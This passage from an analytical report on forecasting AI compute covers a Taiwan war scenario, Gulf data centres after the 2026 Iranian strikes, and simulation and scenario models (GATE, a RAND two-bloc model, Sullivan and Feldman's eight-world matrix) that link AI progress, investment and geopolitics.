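| Full air and sea blockade | Low | 5.3% | 3.2% | 8.9% |
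| Higher tensions without a major crisis | Most likely of the five | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The other two scenarios are the status quo, which Bloomberg Economics doesn't expect to last, and a lasting peace, which it considers highly unlikely. The war would cost about $10.6 trillion, assuming that it causes a year of disruption (although a few months of fighting seems plausible), stays in Asia and the Pacific, and doesn't involve the use of nuclear weapons. None of the five scenarios covers an invasion in which the United States stays out.

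The likelihoods are given only in words, and one reader could take "low" to mean 2 percent while another takes it to mean 15 percent. A 2 percent chance of the war implies an expected loss of about 0.2 percent of a year's world output, and a 15 percent chance implies about 1.4 percent. Borrowing a number from another forecast is risky unless it describes the same event. For example, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate of a 30 percent chance that war derails AI progress covers the period to 2043, includes wars elsewhere, and excludes any war too small to delay AGI beyond that year.

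### What a chips-only model misses

In Bloomberg Economics' blockade scenario, chip stocks run out within weeks and output of advanced electronics falls by 60 percent. In its war scenario, output falls by 75 percent outside China, because factories elsewhere also lose Taiwanese materials and packaging (the step that joins finished chips to memory and connections). The war would also disrupt ports in South Korea, where Samsung and SK hynix make most of the memory for AI chips, and the country's GDP would fall by 23 percent. The AI industry could therefore lose processors and memory, its scarcest input of 2026, at the same time.

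Share prices would fall along with production. TSMC's ten largest customers were worth $14 trillion in early 2026. Two years earlier, its top 20 were worth about $7.4 trillion, according to The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, a reprint of Bloomberg Economics' previous estimate. A 30 percent fall in the ten companies' shares would cost investors $4.2 trillion. Adding this to the $10.6 trillion of lost output would count some losses twice, because share prices already reflect the profits that investors expect from future output. Bloomberg Economics avoids a similar error by keeping only the larger of two shocks for each industry, since a factory without chips loses nothing more when it can't ship its products.

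The financial shock in Bloomberg Economics' model may still be too small. The model assumes that market volatility would rise about as much as it did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but that invasion didn't cut off a vital input for the technology companies that make up over 30 percent of America's main share index. Bloomberg Economics warns that a market crash and a slump in investment could add to its estimates.

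The effect on borrowers would depend on whether their chips were already installed. Installed chips hold their value in a shortage, but a company that had borrowed for a data centre and not yet received the chips would owe interest with no computing capacity to rent out.

Governments would also respond. Bloomberg Economics assumes that trade between the United States and China stops and that American allies put 50 percent tariffs on Chinese goods. It leaves out the bans on critical minerals and magnets that China would probably impose. If China took over Taiwan's chip industry, Washington might extend its export controls to the island, and the chip supply could stay cut off after the fighting ended.

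A forecast that accounts for a war's effect on chip supply but not on investment can be accurate for the first year and too high for the second. World AI compute recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. At that rate, compute starting at 100 would reach 260 after one year and 676 after two. Suppose a war cuts the first year's additions by 75 percent, so that compute reaches only 140, and the factories then reopen undamaged. A model that includes only the chip shortage would assume that growth returns to its old rate, which gives 364 after two years. If investors who lost money in the war fund only half of the second year's additions, the figure is 252. Their losses make no difference in the first year, when chips are scarcer than money, but they limit building once chips are available again.

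Such a model can also miss a shift in the balance of compute between countries. Bloomberg Economics expects Chinese manufacturers to lose about 30 percent of their chips in a war, compared with the 75 percent fall in advanced electronics elsewhere. If AI chips followed the same pattern, the ratio of new American to new Chinese compute would fall by almost two thirds. The real change could be larger or smaller, since AI chips are a small part of both totals. Still, a forecast of the American lead based only on export controls would be of little use in a war.

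### Chip factories outside Taiwan

New factories reduce the exposure slowly. In the Bloomberg Economics report, Bloomberg Intelligence analysts estimate that losing Taiwan's chips would put up to 1.9 million BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen cars at risk in 2026, but about 1 million in 2030, as advanced production expands in the United States and Europe. AI companies can expect a smaller reduction, because their processors need the most advanced manufacturing and specialised packaging.

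TSMC's factory in Arizona began volume production in late 2024, and a year later it made its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell processors. But the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so a blockade would have stopped them too. Moving one stage of production out of Taiwan therefore helps little until the other stages move as well. A chip factory funded now is also unlikely to produce anything before late 2030, near the end of the period that Bloomberg Economics considers.

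Moving production could also affect the chance of war. Taiwan's former president Tsai Ing-wen called the chip industry a "silicon shield" because other countries have a reason to defend the island while they depend on its factories. Factories abroad would make a war less damaging but, if she was right, slightly more likely, so a forecaster has to estimate both effects.

### The Gulf as investor, host and energy supplier

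The Gulf states make few chips, but they supply AI companies with money, sites and energy. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, a company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, is developing the campus. OpenAI and Oracle will operate its $30 billion first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE.

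Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) describes the deal behind the project. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was among Stargate's first backers. ADNOC, the state oil company, also announced a partnership with G42 and OpenAI in November 2026, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

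A war could affect the UAE's investments, its gigawatts of data-centre capacity and its oil at once, though capital, technology and energy analysts might each track only one of these. In October 2026 the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, threatened anyone in the region who helped AI companies involved in attacks on Iran. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) quotes his list of what to withhold as "No finance, equity, land, and energy".

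### Effects of the Iran war in 2026

The physical damage was severe but local. Besides the two sites in the UAE, the March attacks damaged an Amazon data centre in Bahrain, and a second Amazon site in Bahrain was damaged in April. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) found that the disruption was localised and limited, whereas earlier software faults at Amazon had caused worldwide failures. Amazon told customers to move their work elsewhere. By September it still hadn't restored its services in Bahrain and parts of the UAE, and it had given up on recovering data in Bahrain that customers hadn't moved in time.

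Energy prices rose sharply, but not steadily. Brent crude, the international benchmark, traded near $73 a barrel before the war and touched $119 in March, according to Business Today's *Hormuz blockade no bar*. The Straits Times' *Oil back to pre-war levels, as US reassures Gulf allies* (2026) reported that it had returned to its pre-war level by 25 June. It passed $117 again in late October, fell to about $92 by mid-November, and was near $95 in early December, when fighting around the Strait of Hormuz was the most intense since the summer. A forecaster who assumed in March that the high price was permanent, or in June that the crisis was over, would have been wrong within about four months.

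Middle Eastern crude exports recovered even though attacks on ships continued. In October, Iran or its allies struck at least 30 vessels, the most in any month of the war, yet exports averaged 18.99 million barrels a day, slightly above the 18.56 million of the three months before the war. Gulf News' *Brent drops to $88, WTI at $79* attributes the recovery to pipelines that bypass the Strait of Hormuz and to transfers between ships. The recovery was fragile, since flows through the strait in the last full week of October were more than 40 percent below their pre-war level.

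Higher oil prices can make up for lower exports, so Gulf investors won't necessarily have less money. At $110 a barrel, a state can sell a third less oil than it did at $73 and earn the same. States that can bypass the strait may even have gained. Expensive oil affects data centres elsewhere mostly through inflation and interest rates, because power stations in most countries burn little oil.

Oil is also a poor guide to the supply of industrial gases. Qatar normally produces around a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use for cooling, and ships it through the Strait of Hormuz. Before the war, it also supplied roughly 30 percent of Taiwan's liquefied natural gas, a major fuel for the island's power stations. Closing the strait could therefore hurt Taiwanese factories without any move by China, so forecasters shouldn't treat the risks in the two regions as independent. Measuring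 the effect would require data on deliveries to the factories and on their output. Chip prices aren't a reliable measure because memory prices were already rising sharply in 2025.

Observers found the least effect on construction. Consultants and other analysts told EnterpriseAM that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf had generally continued. Insurance costs had risen sharply, and both the closure of the strait and worldwide demand for data centre equipment had caused some delays. Stargate UAE was due to deliver its first 200 megawatts in the last quarter of 2026. In September Microsoft announced more than $10 billion of spending on Gulf technology by 2030, although only $2 billion of that was new.

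These projects began before the war, so they are weak evidence about future ones. Tahir Gok, a consultant on data centres in the region, had heard from several international developers that their boards were more cautious about further investment. A fall in new commitments would appear in capacity figures only a year or two later, and its effect on the world total might be modest. The $100 billion is about 7 percent of what UBS expects companies to spend on AI in 2027 alone, and the Gulf projects will spread it over several years. Losing Gulf investment in American data centres could matter more.

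### The threat to tax overseas data centres

On 20 November 2026 Donald Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. He argued that China would otherwise take them all, and said he wouldn't allow a planned data centre in Finland. Mollman's *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Trump gave no rate or date and admitted he hadn't yet told his own officials. The power to tax belongs to Congress, and Democrats will control both chambers from January, so IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) describes the legal route as uncertain.

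If such a tax became law, its effect on AI compute would depend on conditions in the United States. Companies would move projects home only if the tax exceeded the advantage of building abroad and they could find a site with power. Voters had just backed limits on data centres in 53 of 54 local ballot measures. The Senate had passed a bill to speed up energy projects, but the House had not yet approved it. A forecaster who expects every taxed gigawatt to be built in America instead is therefore assuming that local communities would allow the projects and that the grid could power them.

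The tax might not apply to Stargate UAE, because an Emirati company is building it, but it might still apply to the data centres that Amazon and Microsoft own in the region. Although the tax is meant to bring investment back to the United States, it could reduce Emirati funding for data centres there. The UAE provides that funding as part of a bargain, and would have less reason to do so if American companies stopped building in the Gulf.

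### Can diversification offset the risk?

Some people in the region see the threat as an opening. In The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, David Bach, president of the Swiss business school IMD, called America's unpredictability a risk but also "a tremendous opportunity" for the Gulf. He expects companies to spread their digital services across regions, as they did with supply chains, and to look for stable locations. Chiara Spina of the business school Insead thought the UAE could compete by offering data centres that had proved extremely safe, but after the drone strikes the country has yet to earn that reputation.

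Reuters' sources expected the UAE to replace most of the single campus with a network of sites around the country, and to add air defences and perhaps underground halls. If the 5 gigawatts were split equally among ten sites, a strike that destroyed one would remove 0.5 gigawatts. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who already opposed building American AI data centres in the Gulf before the war, points out that protection is expensive and makes the region less attractive economically.

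How much a network reduces risk depends on how closely the fortunes of its sites are linked. For n equal sites, each with variance σ² in its output and a correlation of ρ with every other, the variance of their average output is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Ten independent sites have a tenth of the variance of one. If the correlation between sites is 0.5, ten still have 55 percent of it, and adding more cannot bring it below 50 percent. Dispersal within the UAE protects against a single drone strike, but all the sites would still rely on American export policy and on shipping through or around Hormuz. Sites on several continents would share fewer of these risks. A company with data centres in Texas, Finland and Abu Dhabi could keep running through a grid freeze in one place and a war in another, but it would still depend on chips from Taiwan.

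## Simulation models that join technology, economy and rivalry

The calculations so far have linked two or three factors at a time and held the rest fixed. A simulation can link many more. The modeller writes an equation for how each quantity changes and sets the starting values, and a computer works through the years in small steps. This year's output affects next year's investment, which affects the compute available the year after.

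The first thing to check in such a model is which quantities are endogenous, meaning that the model calculates them by a rule. Suppose a spreadsheet takes AI capex for 2028 from a bank's forecast. If the user makes the AI systems of 2027 twice as capable, the capex figure does not change. If investment were endogenous, the figure would change according to a rule, which may be wrong but which the reader can at least see. Models differ greatly in which subjects have such rules, and they rarely include rules for how governments act.

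An early example for AI is the compute-centric takeoff model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from doing a small share of economic tasks to doing nearly all of them. Davidson assumed that systems trained with more compute can do harder tasks. He also introduced the "FLOP gap", the difference between the compute AI needs to begin affecting the economy significantly and the compute it needs to do everything. (A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.) Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) uses both ideas and adds a fuller account of where the money for compute comes from.

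### GATE: from investment to automation and back

GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) is an integrated assessment model that links AI development to the economy through three modules. Models of this type are best known from climate research, where they link the economy to the atmosphere.

The AI development module turns money into effective compute (C), which changes according to

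dC/dt = (g − δ)C + I × H × S

Here g is the growth rate of software efficiency, δ the rate at which chips wear out or become obsolete, I the investment in new chips, H the computing power that a dollar of new chips buys, and S the current efficiency of software. Better software improves every chip already installed, while better hardware only helps with new purchases. Epoch AI puts δ at about 30 percent a year and cites estimates that the compute needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. If it halves in 12 months, effective compute would still grow by about 40 percent even if nobody bought chips for a year.

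Fast expansion costs extra because it strains factories and supply chains. In GATE, this extra cost rises faster than the square of the pace of expansion. With illustrative values for the formula, adding 50 percent to the world's chips in a year raises the price per chip to 1.6 times normal, and adding 100 percent raises it to 2.3 times. This single premium represents all the shortages of memory, equipment and building capacity that a real builder would meet one after another.

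The automation module converts compute into the share of tasks that AI can do. Suppose full automation requires a training run of 10³⁶ operations and the FLOP gap is six tenfold increases. Automation then starts to rise at 10³⁰ operations, and each further tenfold increase automates another sixth of the tasks that AI couldn't do at the start. If effective compute for training grows tenfold a year, the transition takes six years. With a gap of three tenfold increases, it takes three years. Running a model for longer can partly make up for less training. In one of Epoch AI's examples, using 100 times as much compute to run a model has the same effect as a tenfold increase in training compute. Compute that isn't used for training is used to run "digital workers", each of which can do as much of a given task as one person.

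The macroeconomic module combines people, digital workers, machinery and natural resources into output. Tasks are complements, so plenty of one can't fully make up for a lack of another, and the tasks that only humans can do limit how much the others add to output. How strong this limit is depends on whether people who lose their work to AI can move to the remaining tasks. GATE offers two extreme assumptions, that everyone moves at once or that nobody moves. The table gives illustrative values for how many times the economy's combined labour input grows if digital workers are unlimited and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, a measure of how easily one replaces another, is 0.5.

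| Share of tasks automated | Nobody can change tasks | Everyone can change tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Automating the first half of all tasks has a modest effect even with unlimited AI labour, and most of the gain comes as automation nears completion. Output grows less than the labour input because production also needs machinery and land, but this pattern still explains why growth in GATE accelerates most at high levels of automation.

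An imaginary social planner divides each year's output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research, and ordinary capital such as buildings. The planner chooses the whole future path of spending to maximize a typical household's total benefit from consumption, with later benefits discounted. More output leaves more to invest in compute, and the added compute raises output further.

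### A planner who spends a fifth of world output

When Epoch AI released the model in March 2025, it reported that the default settings immediately allocate 20 percent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development. More generally, it found that investment in compute might exceed 10 percent of world GDP, about 50 times the level at the time, which implies that actual investment was around 0.2 percent. The 2026 boom brought AI capex to nearly 1 percent of world output, but the share in the default run was still about 20 times that.

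Epoch AI called the 20 percent figure unrealistic and blamed simplifications, such as the assumption that AI can replace human labour in every task without robots or other equipment. Another reason is probably that the planner in the basic version knows in advance how much compute full automation will take, and can invest the whole world's income without persuading anyone. Real investment comes from companies that compete for customers, pay market prices and borrow at interest.

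Suppose $100 of compute bought today will produce benefits worth $400 in ten years. A planner who discounts the future at 5 percent a year values those benefits at $246 today and buys the compute. A company with the same technology expects competition to push down its prices, leaving it a third of the benefits and its customers the rest. If its investors want a return of 10 percent a year, that third is worth $51 today, so the company doesn't invest.

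GATE discounts the future and includes the cost of expanding quickly, but it has no lender who can refuse a loan or raise the interest rate. A sudden demand for $20 trillion a year would certainly raise rates. Adding competition to the model wouldn't always lower investment, because a company may spend heavily to take customers from a rival even if society gains little from the switch.

The planner also invests long before AI produces much, because it already knows the later returns. In the autumn of 2026, two months of flat sales made investors nervous about OpenAI. Nothing similar can happen in GATE's basic version, because results never fall short of what the planner expects. Epoch AI offers two optional additions that make the planner more like real investors. In one, the planner is unsure how much compute automation requires and learns from results. In the other, it undervalues research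 whose benefits go to others. Both tend to reduce investment.

GATE models a single world economy with one planner and no separate states, so it can't represent one country imposing export controls on another. A user could approximate trade restrictions by making compute more expensive to expand, but would first have to forecast the restrictions outside the model, and the higher cost would apply equally to the whole world. A model like this can't be used to forecast China's share of compute or how a war in the Taiwan Strait would affect the American lead.

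Epoch AI advises against reading the results as precise predictions, and their wide range supports this advice. Modeled growth during the period of automation ranges from 2 to 20 times the historical average of about 3 percent a year, or about 6 to 60 percent.

### RAND's leader and follower

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for RAND, centres on a model of rivalry between two economic blocs, one of which gets a head start in artificial general intelligence. Sytsma uses the model to examine whether that bloc's lead fades as the other catches up, or grows until the other can no longer compete.

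The model tracks three gaps between the blocs: how good their AI technology is (x), how widely their economies use it (z), and how much hardware they have to run it on (h). Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio. Zero means the blocs are equal, 0.7 that the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 that it has 100 times as much. The gaps change according to

dx/dt = φ + λ₁x + β × min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ × max(0, z − h)

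dh/dt = ψ + μy + λ₃h

The first term in each equation is the head start, which lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. The λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. If λ₁ is negative, the gap closes as the follower copies the leader's technology. The gap widens if λ₁ is positive, because better AI helps the leader develop still better AI.

The remaining terms link the variables. The leader learns from using AI (β), but only from the use that its hardware allows, so the model takes the smaller of z and h. Better technology leads to wider use (ρ). If use exceeds what the hardware allows, the shortage holds use back (τ).

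The link to capital is μ, through which a richer bloc builds more hardware. The income gap, y, depends on technology, use and ordinary capital (k):

y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z)

Sytsma lets μ range from 0.003 to 0.1, which corresponds to investing between 0.3 and 10 percent of GDP in AI infrastructure each year. The lower figure reflects spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, about $410 billion at an annual rate, and the upper figure represents mobilisation on the scale of a major war. At the upper figure, a leader with twice the follower's income widens its hardware lead by about 7 percent a year, before accounting for any catching up. A leader 100 times as rich as the follower would invest ten times the follower's entire GDP each year.

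### When the lead grows

Sytsma distinguishes four cases, depending on whether hardware limits the use of AI and whether ordinary capital adjusts quickly.

| | Enough hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts fast | The lead grows if βρ > λ₁λ₂ | The lead grows if βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ) |
| Capital adjusts slowly | Same condition, but income gaps open later | Depends on technology, hardware and capital together |

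The condition at the top left is the same as in the earlier example of two leads that sustain each other, where the links must be stronger than the decay. It holds whenever λ₁ is positive, because λ₂ is negative in this model.

The condition at the top right shows that scarce hardware can protect the follower at first but keep it behind once the leader reinvests enough to overcome the shortage. In one of Sytsma's examples, all three gaps shrink by themselves at a rate of 0.15 a year, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With enough hardware, the product of the links (0.08) exceeds the product of the decay rates (0.0225), so the lead grows. When hardware is scarce, 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 is less than 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, so the lead fades. But if the leader reinvests twice as much, with μ at 0.1, the two sides become 0.02 and 0.0075, and the lead grows again.

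The length of the head start determines how far apart the blocs are when the other forces become dominant, but not whether they then converge, so it is not one of these conditions. In the simulations with fast capital, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs that reached a 100-fold income gap from 46 to 62 percent, while the share that converged stayed at around 20 percent.

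### What the shares in 4,000 runs mean

Nobody knows the strength of most of these links, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times. Each run drew the uncertain parameters at random from a range in which every value was equally likely. Averaged over all head starts and both speeds of capital adjustment, the results after 20 simulated years were:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The blocs converge | 21% |
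| The lead grows, but the income gap stays below 100-fold | 28% |
| The income gap reaches 100-fold | 51% |

In the middle group, the leader was only about 30 percent richer on average. In the last group, 96 percent of the runs had a positive λ₁, which means that technology was self-reinforcing.

The table's 51 percent share for extreme dominance depends on the parameter ranges sampled, so it is not an estimate of how likely that outcome is. The range for λ₁ runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62.5 percent of the runs had a positive value, which makes technology self-reinforcing from the start. With these equations, every one of those runs had to diverge. At most 37.5 percent of all runs could converge, and more than half of those did.

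Readers can replace this implicit assumption with their own. About 78 percent of the runs with self-reinforcing technology reached the 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the other runs. A reader who gives self-reinforcing technology a 10 percent chance, and accepts the rest of the model, would put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13 percent.

The upper limit for λ₁ is itself the product of several guesses. Sytsma starts from an estimate that software progress doubles effective compute every six months, which is a growth rate of 1.4 a year, and that automated research could make this progress three to six times as fast. The formula is

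λ₁ = θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4

where m is the speed-up, s the part of software progress that matters for general technology, and θ the part of the advantage that the follower fails to copy. With m at 4, s at one half and θ at one quarter, λ₁ comes to 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5. If the follower copied nine tenths of the advantage instead of three quarters, the limit would be 0.21, and only about 41 percent of the draws would be positive.

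The formula also doesn't match the equation that uses it. If the leader's technology improves faster than the follower's by a constant 0.5 a year, x rises by 0.5 every year. But the equation multiplies λ₁ by x, so the gap widens faster as it grows. Starting from x = 1, a constant rise of 0.5 a year would bring x to 3.5 after five years, which means technology 33 times as good as the follower's. The equation with λ₁ at 0.5 brings x to 12.2 in the same time, a ratio of nearly 200,000. Sytsma points out that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the lead would grow very large but stay finite.

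A subtler problem is that the model draws each parameter independently, although some of them probably have common causes. For instance, AI that learns a lot from use is probably also AI that businesses are keen to adopt, so β and ρ should tend to be high together. If each is evenly spread between 0 and 1, the chance that both exceed 0.7 is 9 percent when they are independent and 30 percent when they always move together.

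Likewise, a government that saw its technology improving itself would have good reason to spend heavily on hardware, which would make μ high when λ₁ is high. Although the equations link technology to capital, the simulations draw these parameters independently, so self-reinforcing technology comes with peacetime spending as often as with wartime spending. A modeller could fix this by drawing related parameters jointly, but would need to estimate how closely they are related.

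### Trying to stop the leader

Sytsma also tested what the follower can do once the leader is five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" combines tight limits on the leader's access to advanced chips with measures against its supply chains and construction. The medium version reduces β and μ by a fifth, raises τ by two fifths, and lowers λ₁ by 0.04 and λ₃ by 0.02. "Ecosystem containment" is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other markets through standards, procurement rules and similar measures. The table gives the percentage of runs that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold gap but did not do so within 20 years.

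| Policy | Self-reinforcing technology | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |

The contrast in the medium row follows from the size of the intervention. If λ₁ is 0.25, the technology gap doubles by itself in 2.8 years. Lowering λ₁ to 0.21 raises the doubling time to 3.3 years, but the lead keeps growing. Where the lead depends on several links that together only just outweigh the decay, weakening each link a little can reverse it, as in the scarce-hardware example. Acting earlier helped most in the first group, where strong denial prevented the 100-fold gap about a quarter of the time if the follower didn't wait.

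The figures in the second column are less certain because they come from just over 80 runs. All the figures also depend on what the modeller called "medium". A policy that lowered λ₁ by 0.3 would look far more effective, but we can't learn from the model whether any real policy could do that.

In full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader. American chip controls do the reverse, which Sytsma didn't test, so the table doesn't show whether they work. No one in the model retaliates or finds a way around the policy, as China has done in reality. The intervention changes the parameters once, and they stay fixed for the rest of the 20 years.

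### Two models with more politics

Other researchers have started from world politics and added AI. The University of Denver's Pardee Center runs International Futures, a model of 186 countries in which population, energy, finance, government and several other systems affect one another. In principle, this suits a joint forecast far better than a model with one planner. In *Modeling Artificial Intelligence and Exploring its Impact*, Scott, Solórzano and colleagues (2017) described how they added AI to the model.

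Scott and colleagues scored six fields, including machine learning, language processing and reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 10. They gave each field its own growth rate, which they estimated from benchmarks, investment and research activity. In the model, general AI arrives when reasoning reaches 5 and the other five fields reach 10, which the standard forecast put between 2040 and 2050. In that version, the scores had no effect on the rest of the model, including economic growth, trade and the balance of power.

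Such judgements also age quickly. Language processing started at 2 out of 10 in 2015, and Scott and colleagues thought a machine with full language abilities was "more of a distant dream than a short-term reality". They published this five years before ChatGPT came out.

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models two rival nations using system dynamics, a method that represents the world as stocks, flows and feedback loops with delays. Each nation needs chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. As AI grows, one of these becomes scarce, which prompts investment in new capacity. That capacity arrives after a delay that varies by resource. If it arrives too late, the shortage suppresses the demand that justified building it. A country with plenty of chips can therefore grow quickly for a while and then stall for lack of electricity.

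Each nation can also attack the other's resources. Clancy and Naugle include drone strikes on data centres, which Iran carried out while they were working on the paper, as well as cyberattacks and economic pressure. A less obvious weapon is propaganda that inflames local opposition to data centres and to the power and water projects they need. Opposition in American towns exists without foreign help, but a forecaster who treats it as purely domestic could miss foreign efforts to inflame it.

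Clancy and Naugle also propose a measure of sovereignty: the share of a nation's AI computing power that it controls itself. A country that uses 10 units and controls 4 of them would score 0.4. For now, the model is a diagram showing which quantities affect which, with no numbers on the arrows. The growth curves in the paper are hypotheses, not results. They plan to turn the diagram into a working simulation.

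### What the models connect, and how to set their parameters

| Model | Determined inside the model | Fixed from outside or missing | Treatment of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's GATE | Compute, automation, output, investment | Competing companies, lenders, physical equipment such as robots | None |
| Sytsma's two blocs | Gaps in technology, use, hardware and income | Strength of every link, saving rates, trade between the blocs | Two rivals that make no decisions |
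| Scott and colleagues' version of International Futures | Economies, energy, population and politics of 186 countries | Growth of AI, and its effects on everything else | Many, but unaffected by AI |
| Clancy and Naugle's diagram | Resources, investment and attacks, without numbers | Better chips and more efficient training | Two rivals that respond to each other |

GATE and the RAND model have equations for how AI develops and pays for itself, but they don't simulate government decisions. The model in which rivals respond to each other has no numbers. A forecaster who needs capability, investment and policy to respond to one another therefore still has to add policy by hand, for example by running GATE or the RAND model several times under different assumptions about what governments do and assigning a probability to each run.

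A model that joined all three would need even more parameters, and there is already too little data to set the existing ones. Some of Sytsma's parameters are based on good statistics, such as capital's share of income, which has been about 30 to 35 percent in rich countries for decades. Others rely on analogies. For example, the speed at which the follower catches up in using AI is based on the four years that smartphones took to spread from 10 to 50 percent of people. β and ρ, the central links in the model, have no precedent, so their range runs from no effect to a very strong one.

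Matching a model to present conditions is a weak test. Epoch AI chose GATE's starting level of automation so that spending on compute would match its actual share of the economy, but in the default run that spending still jumped to a fifth of world output.

A longer history would be of limited help, because different models can fit it equally well. Suppose the leader's advantage has been growing at a rate of 0.7 a year. Two leads that each decay at 0.2 and feed each other with a strength of 0.9 would produce this rate, and so would technology that reinforces itself at 0.7 with no other links. A policy that halves one of the links between the two leads would cut the growth rate to 0.44 in the first model but have no effect in the second, which has no such link. The choice between policies therefore depends on which model is right, and data on the size of the lead can't show that.

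Measuring the links directly would be more useful, and METR's study of Anthropic is one of the few attempts. METR estimated a speed-up of between 1.3 and 3 times. If AI caused all of that speed-up, and we accept the rest of Sytsma's formula, λ₁ is between 0.05 and 0.35. A technology gap would take about 13 years to double by itself at the lower value, and about two years at the higher one.

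## Written scenarios and war games

Real governments change their minds, misread rivals and act rashly. For example, the US agreed to sell China the H200 chip and China then refused it, and Donald Trump threatened to tax overseas data centres before he had told his own officials. The simulations above cannot include such decisions because they follow fixed rules, but a written scenario, which describes an internally consistent course of events, can. In a war game, participants play the governments and companies and make the decisions themselves. Both methods can easily combine technology, money and politics, but it is hard to know how much to trust the results.

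### A matrix of eight worlds

The most systematic scenarios start from a matrix. Analysts choose a few important unresolved questions and give each one two or more possible answers. They combine the answers, discard any combinations that contradict themselves, and describe the rest. Finally, they list signs that would show which scenario is unfolding.

Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who used to build AI systems for the government, published such a matrix in *Foreign Affairs* in early 2026. In the essay, reprinted in Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they ask three questions. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or will it level off? Will breakthroughs be easy or hard for rivals to copy? Is China racing to build the most advanced models,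 or concentrating on using and imitating them?

| World | AI progress | Copying | China | Consequences for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Possible state-led crash programme, with export controls as tight as officials can enforce |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Sole leadership, with high spending but no mobilisation |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Rapid proliferation, and many AI companies fail |
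| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief lead, best used to strengthen defences |
| 5 | Levels off | Hard | Racing | A long innovation race with steady research spending |
| 6 | Levels off | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable lead and time to work on safety |
| 7 | Levels off | Easy | Racing | A race to sell AI abroad, while investors hold back |
| 8 | Levels off | Easy | Not racing | Investment follows sales, as with 5G networks |

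Sullivan and Feldman keep all eight worlds, although some look unstable. If the United States reached superintelligence, they write, China would "likely flip into racing mode overnight", which would turn World 2 into World 1. They also expect Beijing's choice to depend on how fast it thinks AI is improving.

Treating related uncertainties as independent can give the wrong probabilities. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that superintelligence is achievable, and China races in 70 percent of the cases where it is and 30 percent of the cases where it isn't. China then races in 46 percent of all cases. A planner who multiplied 40 percent by 46 percent would put the chance that superintelligence is achievable and China races at 18 percent, but the correct figure is 28 percent.

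None of Sullivan and Feldman's three questions is about investment, which they derive from the answers. In World 7, for example, investors hold back because they can't profit from something that rivals copy at once. Sullivan and Feldman warn that investors may panic too early or keep spending too long, but none of their worlds begins with a credit crisis that stops progress. A planner worried about the debts of data centre builders would need to add a fourth question, which would double the number of worlds to sixteen.

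They advise the government to pick the world it considers most likely, test each policy against that world, and then ask which policies would also work in the other worlds or could be reversed. Export controls do badly on this test because, although essential in World 1, they could backfire in World 7 and are nearly useless in World 3 if China develops its own chips.

The signs to watch are the pace of progress at the frontier, the speed at which rivals copy new abilities, and changes in Chinese investment, but the essay sets no thresholds for them. The best Chinese models are about six months behind American ones, and one official could call that easy copying while another called it hard. Officials can't use the matrix to settle that disagreement unless the government agrees beforehand how short a lag must be for copying to count as easy.

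### The OECD's four levels of progress

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, varied the technology first. They reviewed research, interviewed experts and extrapolated trends to describe four classes of progress by 2030:

- progress stalls: AI does tasks that take people hours, but needs a lot of help
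- progress slows: AI does well-defined tasks that take people hours or days
- progress continues: AI does many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month
- progress accelerates: AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks in general

They scored each class from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation, and added eight variants, such as AI that is useful only in digital settings. This describes the technology in far more detail than "superintelligence or not". However, stalls caused by a lack of money and by the limits of current methods would fall into the same class, though a finance ministry would want to prepare for them differently.

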